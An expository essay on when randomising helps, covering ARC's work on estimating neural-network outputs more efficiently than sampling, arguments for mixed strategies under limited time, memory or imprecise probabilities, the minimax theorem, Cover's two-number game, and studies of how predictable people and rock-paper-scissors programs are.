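The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, is trying to do this for neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "matching sampling principle", which is roughly that a short explanation of a network's structure is always enough to estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling would, in about the same computing time. ARC cites Yudkowsky's rule about worse-than-random methods as a similar idea.

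ARC is interested in failures that are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with roughly a million trials each, and multiply the results. But an incomplete understanding can lead to a wrong estimate. A circuit that outputs 1 when "A and B" and "B and C" are both true might seem to do so 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time on random inputs. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves depend on B.

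*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on simple networks with random weights. Its method calculates how each layer changes the known distribution of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It keeps track of averages, correlations and further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version tested did worse than sampling.

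The method was particularly good at rare events. With the computation needed to sample about 5,700 inputs, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event. But Wu and colleagues have not yet extended the method to trained networks, which have structure that random weights lack. They conjecture that it should eventually be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without playing any games.

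ARC then launched a public contest to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The networks in its first phase had 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by one of the participants, reports that calculating layer by layer did badly at this depth because small errors built up. In one comparison, the layer-by-layer calculation had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The best published entries ran carefully chosen inputs through the network. One replaced random inputs with a fixed set pointing in 66,048 evenly spread directions, and narrowly beat the best published method that used random samples. This gives Jaynes's view a little support, since the fixed set took much more thought. The contest's leaders, whose squared errors were roughly a hundred times smaller, published nothing about their methods.

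An ARC researcher explains that ARC's methods may pick cases to examine at random, provided that they don't assume the remaining cases are similar. Suppose a program checks a thousand numbers below 2³⁰ to estimate whether an even or an odd number of prime factors is more common in that range. Sampling would extrapolate any imbalance among the thousand to all the rest. ARC's kind of estimator would count the thousand but treat the rest as evenly split, unless there was some reason to expect otherwise.

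### When there is no time to think

The simpler of Icard's two reasons for randomising is that an agent may have to act before it has finished thinking. If the best option it has found by then involves tossing a coin, it should toss the coin. A penalty kicker who studied the goalkeeper for long enough might find Jaynes's better method, a definite choice with better than even odds. A kicker who hasn't found one in time can still choose a side at random, which guarantees that the goalkeeper can't do better than guess.

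Medical trials raise the same issue. Suppose researchers divide four patients into a treatment group and a placebo group of two each, and know which two have a gene that affects recovery. Dividing them at random would put both carriers in the same group one time in three, which would ruin the comparison. The researchers should instead put one carrier in each group. If nothing else mattered, any split that did this would be equally good.

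But real researchers can't list everything that might affect recovery. Randomising makes it likely that the differences they haven't thought of will even out in a large trial. It also helps persuade regulators, who might otherwise suspect the researchers of giving the treatment to the healthier patients. Icard treats persuasion as a separate matter, because here the coin affects how somebody else will react.

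Trying new things at random can be justified in the same way. A diner who likes one dish at a restaurant could in principle work out the best order in which to try the others, allowing for every possible disappointment and future visit. For most problems of this kind, the exact calculation would take far too long. Choosing at random occasionally ensures that the diner will eventually try everything, although it isn't the best possible plan.

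### When memory is limited

Icard's other reason applies even to an agent with unlimited time to plan. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be a kind that lands heads 99% of the time or a kind that lands heads 90% of the time, and a guesser watches the flips and keeps a running guess about which kind it is. A guesser with a good memory can simply count tails, because 500 flips produce about 5 tails with the first kind and about 50 with the second. But suppose the guesser can remember only its current guess, so it has only two possible memory states.

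The best deterministic plan is to start by guessing 99% and to switch permanently to 90% at the first tails. The guesser will soon be right if the coin is a 90% coin, but a 99% coin will eventually land tails too, and the guesser will be wrong from then on. After 100 flips, the chance that a 99% coin has not yet landed tails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the guesser's chance of being right, averaged over the two coins, is about 68%. This falls to 57% after 200 flips and to just over 50% after 500.

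The guesser needs a way to return to 99%. But if it returned at the next heads, its guess would depend only on the last flip and would be right about 55% of the time. Ideally it would wait for a run of about 30 heads, but it can't count to 30.

Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed in the early 1970s that the guesser should randomise. While it is guessing 90%, it should respond to each heads by switching back to 99% with a probability of about 3%, and otherwise keep its guess. If the coin is a 99% coin, the guesser stays on the right guess for about 100 flips before a tails makes it switch, then takes about 30 flips to switch back, so it is right for roughly 100 of every 130 flips. If the coin is a 90% coin, the guesser stays on the right guess for about 33 flips, then on the wrong one for about 10 until a tails makes it switch back. Either way it is right about 77% of the time, and this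 doesn't decline as the flips go on.

The averaging argument still holds for a guesser that tosses a coin once at the start to choose among deterministic two-state plans. It would do no better than the best of those plans, and after 500 flips all of them perform close to chance. But the randomised guesser makes a new random choice at every heads, and these choices take the place of a counter it doesn't have. To do the same without randomness, it would have to store a list of the choices in advance, and it has no memory for one.

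Icard gives a version with stop signs. A driver will pass 35 of them, each with a 10% chance of an officer, and a ticket costs 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, for an average cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember any earlier signs can't follow that plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, and never stopping costs about 71. Driving through each sign with 10% probability costs about 27.4, so randomising recovers most of what the driver lost by forgetting.

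Zollman, who doubts most arguments for randomising, thinks that forgetfulness may provide the strongest one. He describes a professor who has to turn off the road after the second of two identical barns, but who never remembers whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0 and missing the turn is worth 1. Always turning gives her 0 and never turning gives her 1. If she turns at each barn with probability p, she can expect

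3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/8.

Zollman worries that she will abandon this plan on the road. When she sees a barn, the chance that it's the second one is 3/7, so turning immediately is worth 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which is more than the plan's 9/8. But seeing a barn also changes the value of the plan. She has a 4/7 chance of being at the first barn, where the plan is worth 9/8, and a 3/7 chance of being at the second, where it's worth 3/2. The average is also 9/7, so she gains nothing by turning for certain.

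Limited memory can justify randomising even when the agent is only gathering information. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people have visited during the year but can't keep a list. The owner could randomly choose a formula that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. Regular customers get the same number every time, so their extra visits don't affect the result. The more different customers there are, the smaller the minimum tends to be, and 1 divided by the minimum gives a rough estimate of how many there were. Icard notes that no deterministic method with so little memory can give even an approximately correct answer for every possible sequence of customers.

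Pigeons seem to randomise for similar reasons. In experiments that Armando Machado published in 1993, pigeons pecked at left and right keys and got more food the more evenly they used all possible sequences of a certain length. For single pecks, the birds learned to alternate. For sequences of two, they learned left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect solution is a cycle of eight pecks, and none of the pigeons found it. Almost all of them came to peck in an order that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tosses. Icard suggests that the eight-peck cycle is too much for a pigeon to remember, though he adds that it may also be too hard to discover.

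### When probabilities are imprecise

The averaging argument also assumes that the agent can put a number on every uncertainty. Zollman considers a traveller who has to choose between a short layover and a long one. All she knows about the chance that her first flight will be late is that it lies between 20% and 70%. Suppose that a short layover is worth 1 if the flight is on time and 0 if she misses her connection. A long layover is worth 0.7 if the flight is late and 0.3 if it's on time, because she will then regret the wait. Her expected utilities at the two ends of the range are:

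| | 20% chance of delay | 70% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Short layover | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Long layover | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Fair coin | 0.59 | 0.44 |

One popular rule for such cases is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest expected utility is 0.30 for the short layover, 0.38 for the long one and 0.44 for the coin, so a traveller who follows the rule will strictly prefer to toss the coin. Tossing it hedges between the two layovers, since the short one does badly if delays are likely and the long one does badly if they aren't.

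If the coin picks the short layover, the traveller has an option worth 0.30 by her own rule. She wishes she had booked the long layover, and would like to toss again. If she could, she would ask a friend to toss the coin and not tell her the result, even though finding out would take no effort. An agent with definite probabilities never has this problem, because it tosses a coin only if it would be equally happy with either result.

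Zollman doesn't conclude that imprecise probabilities are a mistake. Some of their defenders reject this particular rule, partly because it leads to regrets like the traveller's. But tossing the coin gives her no information about the weather or the airline. Whatever single probability she settled on, one of the layovers would be at least as good as tossing. At exactly 50%, all three options are worth 0.5.

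### When the toss itself matters

Tossing a coin can also be valuable for reasons other than making a better choice, such as fairness. Suppose a father can go to his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, but not both. A coin toss gives each child an equal chance, which picking one event would not. Zollman notes that this fairness is fragile, because once the coin has landed, the child who lost can ask for another toss on the same grounds.

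In another of his examples, a judgmental acquaintance offers a guest two cookies, one much larger than the other. The acquaintance will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and falsely modest for taking the small one, but he approves of people who toss a coin, so the guest should toss one. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that a cookie is worth the same to the guest however the guest chooses it, and the acquaintance is judging how the guest chooses.

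## What randomising protects and what prediction gains against an opponent

The judgmental acquaintance cared how the guest chose a cookie. An opponent in a zero-sum game has a better reason to care, because any pattern they spot could help them win. In the game below, Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right. The numbers are Row's payoffs, and Column's have the opposite sign.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
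|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays Bottom | −1 | 1 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If Row plays Top, Column's best reply is Right. Row's best reply to Right is Bottom, Column's best reply to Bottom is Left, and Row's best reply to Left is Top again.

If Column can predict Row's move, Row gets −1 every time. But suppose Row plays Top with probability p, using a random draw that Column can't see. Row then averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if Column plays Left, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if Column plays Right. If Column knows p, Column will choose the move that gives Row the lower average. Playing Top more often helps Row against Left and hurts Row against Right, so Row does best at p = 2/5, where both averages are 0.2. Row could announce this probability before every round and still average 0.2, as long as the draw stayed secret.

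Column can do the same calculation. If Column plays Left with probability y, Row averages 3y − 1 from Top and 1 − 2y from Bottom. Column makes the higher of these as low as possible by setting y to 2/5, where both equal 0.2. Row can therefore guarantee an average of 0.2 and Column can stop Row from averaging more, so 0.2 is the value of the game.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations always meet like this, in any zero-sum game with two players who each have a finite number of pure strategies. If V(p, y) is Row's average payoff when the players mix with probabilities p and y, then

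max over p of min over y of V(p, y) = min over y of max over p of V(p, y).

On the left, Row commits to a mixture and Column replies knowing that mixture. On the right, Column commits and Row replies. By the theorem, the order makes no difference when both players can use mixtures. It does matter here in pure strategies, because Row gets −1 by committing first and 1 by replying.

The French mathematician Émile Borel had published several papers on randomised play in the early 1920s, before von Neumann proved his general theorem. In 1934 the statistician R. A. Fisher, apparently unaware of that theorem, proved it for games in which each player has two options. He wanted to settle an old argument about a card game called le Her.

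### Why chess doesn't need a coin

Some games have a value without any mixing. In chess, both players see the whole position before they move. Imagine a tree of every possible game. At the last choice on each branch, the player to move will pick the result they like best, so an analyst can replace that choice with its result, then do the same for the choice before it, and so on back to the opening. At the end, either White has a plan that wins against everything, or Black has one, or both can force a draw. Such a plan works even against an opponent who has read it, so there is no point in hiding it behind a coin. (The tree is far too large to work through like this. A player without the perfect plan may still gain by surprising an opponent with an unusual opening.)

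Taking turns doesn't by itself remove the need to randomise. Poker players take turns, but they can't see each other's cards, and if a player bet heavily only with good cards, opponents would soon learn to infer a good hand from a heavy bet.

Players don't need to randomise in every simultaneous game. In 1943 the American general George Kenney had to concentrate his search aircraft either north or south of the island of New Britain, without knowing which way a Japanese convoy would go. His staff expected two days of bombing if he searched the north, whichever route the convoy took. If he searched the south, they expected three days if the convoy was there but only one if it had gone north, where visibility was poor. The northern route was therefore at least as good for the convoy whatever Kenney did, so he could expect it to go north and his best reply was to search there. Both sides chose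 the north, and neither would have gained by switching.

Randomising matters in a game like Row and Column's, where the best replies form a cycle. If Row and Column took turns instead, the second player would see the first player's move and win. Row would get −1 by going first and 1 by going second. Predicting an opponent's move in a simultaneous game gives a player the same advantage as moving second.

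### What a prediction is worth

Suppose Row can predict Column's move, including the result of any random draw. If Column knows this, mixing is useless, because Row will get 2 whenever the draw comes up Left and 1 whenever it comes up Right. Column should therefore play Right every time. If Column doesn't know and keeps playing the equilibrium mixture, Row gets 2 in two rounds out of five and 1 in the other three, an average of 1.4.

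| Situation | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Column predicts Row's move | −1 |
| Row plays Top with probability 2/5, and Column knows only the probability | 0.2 |
| Row predicts Column's move, and Column knows it | 1 |
| Row predicts Column's move, and Column unknowingly plays the equilibrium mixture | 1.4 |

Private randomness is therefore worth 1.2 a round to Row if Column could otherwise predict Row's moves. Being able to predict Column is worth another 0.8 if Column knows about it and 1.2 if not, so keeping it secret is worth 0.4. If the effort of predicting outweighs the gain from it, Row should go back to drawing at random.

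Predicting the distribution is worth much less than predicting the move. If Row knows that Column plays Left 40% of the time, Row still averages only 0.2, which Row could have guaranteed by mixing without knowing anything about Column. If Column plays Left half the time, Row can average 0.5 by knowing this and playing Top every round, but 1.5 by predicting each move. The difference between these two averages is the expected value of perfect information. When Column plays Left with probability y, it is 3y for y up to 2/5 and 2(1 − y) above that. It is therefore largest at y = 2/5, Column's equilibrium mixture, where knowing the distribution gains Row nothing.

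In matching pennies, a guesser who is right with probability q gains an average of 2q − 1 units a round, the same as on an even-money bet of 1 unit. A guesser who is right 55% of the time gains an average of 0.1 units a round. One who is right only 30% of the time can gain an average of 0.4 by showing the opposite of each guess.

If the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin in private, q is one half for every guesser, because the toss is independent of anything the guesser knows about the opponent. A guesser who had studied the opponent for years would do no better than one who showed heads every time.

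A clever guesser can still gain against opponents who don't always use a private fair coin. Suppose an opponent tosses one in half the rounds and otherwise follows a habit the guesser has worked out. Even if the guesser can't tell which rounds are which, the guess is right 75% of the time and the guesser gains 0.5 a round on average. If the opponent tosses the coin in a fraction f of the rounds, the average gain is 1 − f a round.

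The formula also applies to Row's game. Suppose Column plays the equilibrium mixture, and Row has a forecast that is right with probability q whichever move Column makes. By following the forecast, Row averages 2.4q − 1 a round, which is 1.2 × (2q − 1) more than the value of the game. A forecast that is right 60% of the time therefore adds 0.24 a round.

Prediction can replace randomising only if a player can foresee the opponent's move and the opponent can't foresee the player's. In matching pennies, for example, a guesser might always show whichever side the opponent has shown more often so far, or heads if the two are level. This rule does well against an opponent who tosses a biased coin, but an opponent who knows the rule can work out every guess in advance, show the other side and win every round. A private coin toss doesn't require either player to foresee anything.

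### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) recommends a method by which Row would skip the equilibrium calculation and play Top if Left seems more than 40% likely, or Bottom if it seems less likely. At exactly 40%, it doesn't matter what Row does. Icard gives the same advice for rock-paper-scissors, that a player who thinks rock even slightly more likely than the other two moves should play paper, and that any random choice would be worse.

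Kadane and Larkey accept that this makes many of game theory's distinctions look unimportant, including whether a game has two players or more and whether it is zero-sum. A player forms beliefs and acts on them in every case. Kadane and Larkey think repetition matters more than theorists had supposed, which makes sense because earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent.

The game theorist John Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that they were ignoring the important fact that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Suppose Row thinks there is a 50% chance that Column will play Left, and therefore plays Top. A rational Column who can follow Row's reasoning will play Right, so Row could have worked out that the estimate was wrong. The same kind of reasoning rules out any estimate other than 40%. Harsanyi added that even when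 players don't expect complete rationality, game theory can help them form sensible expectations.

This is a good reply about what Row should believe, but it doesn't show that Row should randomise. If Row is certain that Column plays Left exactly 40% of the time, then Top, Bottom and every mixture of the two are worth 0.2. Kadane and Larkey could accept Harsanyi's estimate and still tell Row to play Top. Their advice is also better when Row has good evidence that Column isn't following the theory.

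Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, identify a problem with talking about Row's probabilities at all. Decision theorists usually define someone's probability for an event by the bets they would accept on it. But offering Row a bet on Column's move may change how Column plays, whereas offering a bet on the weather doesn't affect the weather.

In their example, two players get 7 each if they choose Bottom and Right, 1 each if they choose Top and Left, and nothing otherwise. Bottom and Right is the obvious outcome. Two bets are then added, one giving the row player an extra 8 if the column player chooses Left, and the other giving the column player an extra 8 if the row player chooses Top. Top and Left now gives each player 9, while Bottom and Right still gives each 7. The bets were meant only to measure the players' beliefs, but Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory for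 choosing among equilibria selects Bottom and Right in the original game and Top and Left with the bets.

Aumann and Dreze avoid this problem by considering a smaller set of preferences. Row compares only available strategies, definite outcomes, and lotteries over both. If these preferences are consistent, they can always be explained by probabilities for Column's moves. Aumann and Dreze conclude that the same logic applies to opponents as to nature, which supports Kadane and Larkey. The game's value to Row then depends on Row's beliefs. If Row thinks Column has a 50% chance of playing Left, the game is worth 0.5, though Row can guarantee only 0.2.

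### The risk of being found out

Row still lacks a positive reason to randomise against a Column who plays the equilibrium mixture. Reny and Robson (2004) supply one in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. In their model, each player thinks there is some chance that the opponent will learn the probabilities in the player's mixed strategy. Those probabilities reveal the player's move only if the player isn't mixing.

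Suppose Row puts this chance at 10%, and Column plays the equilibrium mixture the rest of the time. If Row has decided on either Top or Bottom, the average payoff is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.08. If Row plays Top with probability 2/5, the average payoff is 0.2 whether or not Column finds out. Without the risk, all three strategies would tie, but even a one-in-a-million risk makes mixing better. The averaging argument against coins doesn't apply, because it assumes that Column's behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities Row chooses.

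A larger risk of discovery can justify mixing even if Column usually deviates slightly from equilibrium. Suppose Column plays Left 45% of the time unless they find out what Row is doing. Always playing Top earns Row 0.35 if Column doesn't find out and −1 if they do. Row should always play Top if the risk of discovery is below one in nine, and play the safe mixture if it is higher.

Theorists had disagreed about what a mixed strategy represents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that a player randomises to conceal the move. On a later view that began with Harsanyi, the probabilities describe only the opponent's uncertainty, so the player may have a definite reason for every move and never randomise. Reny and Robson combine these views by treating Row's equilibrium strategy as partly deliberate randomising and partly Column's uncertainty about which randomisation Row will use. They show that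 at least some of the randomising is real whenever the best replies in an equilibrium form a cycle, as they do here.

If Row draws Top and the draw stays secret, Row gains nothing by drawing again, because Top and Bottom have the same expected payoff against Column's equilibrium mixture. Top by itself guarantees only −1, but that is the payoff against a Column who knows Row has drawn it.

### Safety and exploitation

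Row's equilibrium mixture is a safe strategy, and in this game it earns exactly 0.2 whatever Column does. That protects Row from a clever Column, but it also means that Row gains nothing from a foolish one. (This isn't true of every game. If Column had a third option that paid Row 3 regardless, the safe mixture would collect 3 whenever Column was silly enough to choose it.)

Exploitation means departing from the safe strategy to profit from a pattern in the opponent's play. Suppose Column has been playing Left 60% of the time. Top is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 on average, and Bottom is worth −0.2. Playing Top more often increases both what Row gains from the pattern and what Row can lose if Column switches to Right.

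| Row's probability of Top | Average payoff if Left stays at 60% | Average payoff if Column switches to Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (safe) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 |

Each step up gains 0.2 if the pattern continues and loses 0.4 if Column has switched, so two successful rounds offset one round of being caught. If Row is more than two-thirds sure that the pattern will continue, Row should exploit it by playing Top every time. If Row is unwilling to average less than zero in the worst case, Row could play Top half the time and still make 0.3 from the pattern.

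The pattern may be due to chance, though. A Column who played the equilibrium mixture would still play Left at least 15 times in 25 rounds about 3% of the time. Column may also be setting a trap. As long as Row plays safe, Row averages 0.2 whatever Column does, so Column loses nothing by playing Left too often. Column can wait for Row to start playing Top and then switch to Right.

People can learn to exploit an opponent's patterns if the opponent isn't planting them to mislead. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, subjects played repeatedly against a computer that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. They spotted and exploited departures from equilibrium, though some did better than others.

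### The two-number game

The post *Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal* describes a game in which a robber called ROB chooses any two different numbers. An arbiter secretly tosses a fair coin to decide which one to hand to the player, who must say whether it is the larger. ROB has stolen the player's method and chooses his numbers to defeat it. The puzzle is whether the player can still be right more than half the time, which looks impossible.

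No deterministic method can guarantee that the player is right more than half the time. Given any three numbers, such a method must give the same answer, "larger" or "smaller", for at least two of them. If ROB picks those two, the player gives the same answer whichever one the arbiter hands over, and is right exactly half the time.

Suppose ROB can use only 0, 1 and 2. The player should say "smaller" on seeing 0 and "larger" on seeing 2, so the difficulty is what to say on seeing 1. If the player always says "larger" on seeing 1, ROB can hold the player to 50% by choosing 1 and 2, and if the player always says "smaller", ROB can do the same by choosing 0 and 1. But if the player tosses a private coin on seeing 1, either pair gives the player a 75% chance, because the player sees 1 half the time and is then right half the time, and is otherwise certain to be right. If ROB chooses 0 and 2,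 the player is always right.

With no limit on the numbers, the player can draw a threshold at random, for instance from a bell curve, and say "larger" if the number is at least as big as the threshold. The player is certain to be right if the threshold lies between ROB's two numbers, and otherwise has an even chance. A bell curve gives every interval some probability, however small, so the player's overall chance of being right is always above one half.

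The post's solution is a more general version. The player chooses any function P that always increases and stays between 0 and 1, and on seeing x says "larger" with probability P(x). If ROB's numbers are a and b, with a the smaller, the player's chance of being right is

½P(b) + ½(1 − P(a)) = ½ + (P(b) − P(a))/2.

Since P increases, this is more than one half. *A Generalized Cover's Problem* (2018) points out that the random threshold is a special case, in which P(x) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than x. One commenter on the post suggests P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the player a 61.6% chance if ROB picks 0 and 1, but only about 50.0014% if he picks 10 and 11.

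The information theorist Thomas Cover, who also studied the forgetful coin-guesser with Hellman, published the game in 1987. His original statement, quoted in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (2020), didn't include the answer. Stein (2026) notes in *Using the Cover Guessing Game Strategy* that some trace the basic idea to David Blackwell's papers from the 1950s.

ROB has stolen the method, so he knows the distribution of thresholds but not the threshold the player will draw. If he could also see the draw, he would choose two numbers above it and hold the player to 50%. A commenter on the puzzle says that a player without a source of randomness that ROB can't predict is "screwed". The player also relies on the arbiter's coin. If ROB could decide which number to hand over, he could always hand over 0 and keep back either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and no method would do better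 than chance.

The player has an advantage, but ROB can make it as small as he likes. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) solves the game for whole numbers from 1 to m + 1. When both play their best, the player wins with probability ½ + 1/(2m), which is 75% for three numbers and 50.5% for 101. ROB holds the player to this by choosing a random pair of neighbouring numbers. Unless the player sees 1 or m + 1, the other number is then equally likely to be one higher or one lower.

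If ROB can use any whole number, the value of the game is exactly one half, but he has no best strategy. For any strategy he chooses, some threshold method wins more than 50% of the time, and he could have reduced that margin by using a wider range. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a best strategy only in games with finitely many pure strategies, so it doesn't apply here. In a repeated game, ROB can widen the range by one number each round. Even a player who knew he was doing this could expect only about 504 wins in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 500 from blind guessing.

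ROB's choice of numbers has to be hard to predict. Some commenters on the post assume that he should pick numbers very close together, which Gnedin calls a common fallacy. Close numbers make it unlikely that a random threshold will land between them, but they don't protect ROB if the player can spot a pattern. If he always picks a multiple of 3 and the next number up, such as 6 and 7 or 300 and 301, a player who notices can say "smaller" for every multiple of 3 and "larger" for everything else, and never be wrong. ROB would do better with numbers a thousand apart, chosen at random from a range of many millions.

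A player who knows how ROB chooses his numbers doesn't need to randomise. Gnedin shows that some deterministic rule is then at least as good as any random one, as Kadane and Larkey would expect. If the two numbers are independent draws from the same known continuous distribution, the best rule is to say "larger" for anything above the median, which is right 75% of the time.

Stein applies the threshold method to numbers from an experiment, such as two spins of a roulette wheel. The player sees the first result and guesses whether the second, which may not have happened yet, will be lower or higher. A random threshold gives the player better than even odds, even if the player knows nothing about the experiment. In one of Stein's examples, the possible results are 2, 4, 6, 14 and 18, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If ties are left out, a threshold drawn at random from the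 odd numbers between 1 and 19 is right 66% of the time. A player who knows the probabilities can fix the threshold at 3 and be right 83% of the time. Against ROB, who would choose 4 and 6, a threshold of 3 would be right 50% of the time.

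## How predictable people and programs are

Even the best predictor gains no advantage over an opponent who chooses moves by tossing a fair coin in private. But most people choose their moves in their heads, and most programs choose theirs by rules, so their moves may follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. Researchers have looked for such patterns in laboratory subjects, professional athletes, contest programs and language models.

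### People in the laboratory

In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) had people play a simple card game. Each player shows a joker, an ace, a two or a three. The first player wins if both show jokers, or if neither does and their cards differ. Otherwise the second player wins. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds. On average, O'Neill's subjects played each card and won almost exactly as often as the equilibrium predicts, but they differed from one another more than it predicts.

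A predictor can exploit those differences. Suppose half of the second players show the joker 60% of the time and the other half show it 20% of the time, with the other three cards equally likely. On average, they show the joker at the ideal rate of 40%. But a first player who knew which kind of opponent they faced could win 60% of rounds against those who show the joker more often by always showing it, and 53% against the others by never showing it.

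Players can also be predictable in the order of their moves. In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier rounds. Several players were reacting to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this to mean that the players didn't believe their opponents were following the equilibrium.

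*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports a similar dependence in rock-paper-scissors. For 36 of 90 people, the next move depended significantly on whether they had just won, lost or tied. If nobody's moves had depended on this, a test at the usual 5% level would have picked out about four or five people by chance. The other 54 people's moves may have followed patterns that this test doesn't detect.

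In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs each built a machine to exploit such habits in games of matching pennies against people. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, such as the player winning, making the same choice again and winning again. If the player had reacted in the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted the same reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Both machines won more often than they lost.

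Programs that played rock-paper-scissors on the web were doing the same by 1999. Perry Friedman, who wrote one of them, said that they beat most people and that people who tried to be random failed miserably. He gave no figures, but he explained that most people won't play rock ten times in a row because it doesn't look random.

Sometimes a predictor doesn't need to have seen the opponent play. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) describes a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested on people in 2001. In each cell below, the first number is Row's prize and the second is Column's, both in multiples of a base prize.

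| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. When k is 2, the game is ordinary matching pennies with different prizes, and both players should choose each action half the time. When k is 8, Row has a large prize to aim for. But Column's prizes haven't changed, so Row still has to play Top half the time to make Left and Right equally good for Column. Column should now play Left only one time in eight.

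With prizes in the same proportions as k = 8, 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects in Row's position played Top, so they were very easy to predict, even for a stranger. A Column player who expected this and played Right would average 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.96, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. The Row players weren't necessarily being foolish, because Top is the better choice if Column plays Left more than one time in eight. The game is also no longer zero-sum, so Column doesn't pay for Row's large prize.

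### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Laboratory subjects are usually beginners playing for small sums, whereas professional athletes have practised for years and have a lot to lose. A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. In equilibrium the server should win the same share of points on both sides, since otherwise the server could win more points by serving more often to the more successful side.

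Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 on matches between top players. The win rates on the two sides were close to equal, as the theory predicts. But even the best players switched sides too often, as people do when they try to invent a random sequence. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found equal success rates on both sides in professional penalty kicks, without the excess switching. Studying those kickers' past choices would therefore have done little to help a goalkeeper predict the next kick.

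Small samples can make players look better at this than they are. Suppose a server wins 60% of points on one side and 70% on the other. With 100 serves to each side, a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about two times in three. *Nash at Wimbledon* re-examines the question with about half a million serves, using a new test suited to many short matches. The test includes a random element, so it gives a spread of results. At the 5% level, almost none of the results for men's second serves rejected the theory, but 44.9% did for women's first serves and 16.0% for women's second serves. The women were still far closer to the theory than subjects in comparable laboratory experiments.

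Equal win rates show that the server can't gain by favouring one side, but the receiver might still be able to predict the next serve. For example, a server who strictly alternated would be predictable despite using both sides equally. The excess switching that Walker and Wooders found is therefore more useful to an opponent than any imbalance between the sides.

Professionals may also be good at mixing only in their own sport. Another group of economists tested bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players in the laboratory. Like the college students in the same experiments, they generally didn't play close to equilibrium. An earlier laboratory study had found that soccer professionals did.

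### Rock-paper-scissors programs

In 1999 the computer scientist Darse Billings organised a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs, with matches of 1,000 rounds. A program could see every earlier move in the match but not its opponent's name. Billings barred programs that just played at random (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*). He said nobody should want to enter one, because it was guaranteed to finish in the middle of the field. Everyone knew that some weak programs would take part, so a program had to exploit them to finish first and couldn't do so by drawing every match.

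Random programs had the same middling results in a later online contest. RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions* reported that a random program won about 50% of its matches, while the leaders won 80% to 90%. The leaders could win that often by predicting single rounds only slightly better than chance. With a point for each win and a point off for each loss, a program that gained an average of 0.03 points a round would win about 87% of its 1,000-round matches.

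Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the 1999 contest with a method similar to that of Poe's schoolboy. It makes several predictions of the opponent's next move, for instance from the opponent's most frequent move or from what happened after similar stretches of play earlier in the match. If a prediction is rock, the obvious reply is paper. But an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so the next reply is rock, and if the opponent expects that too, the next is scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three replies. The program gets three more strategies by treating the opponent as if it used the same method to predict the program's moves. It keeps score of how each strategy would have done so far and plays the one with the best record. One of its predictors guesses at random, which gives the program something to fall back on when the others are losing.

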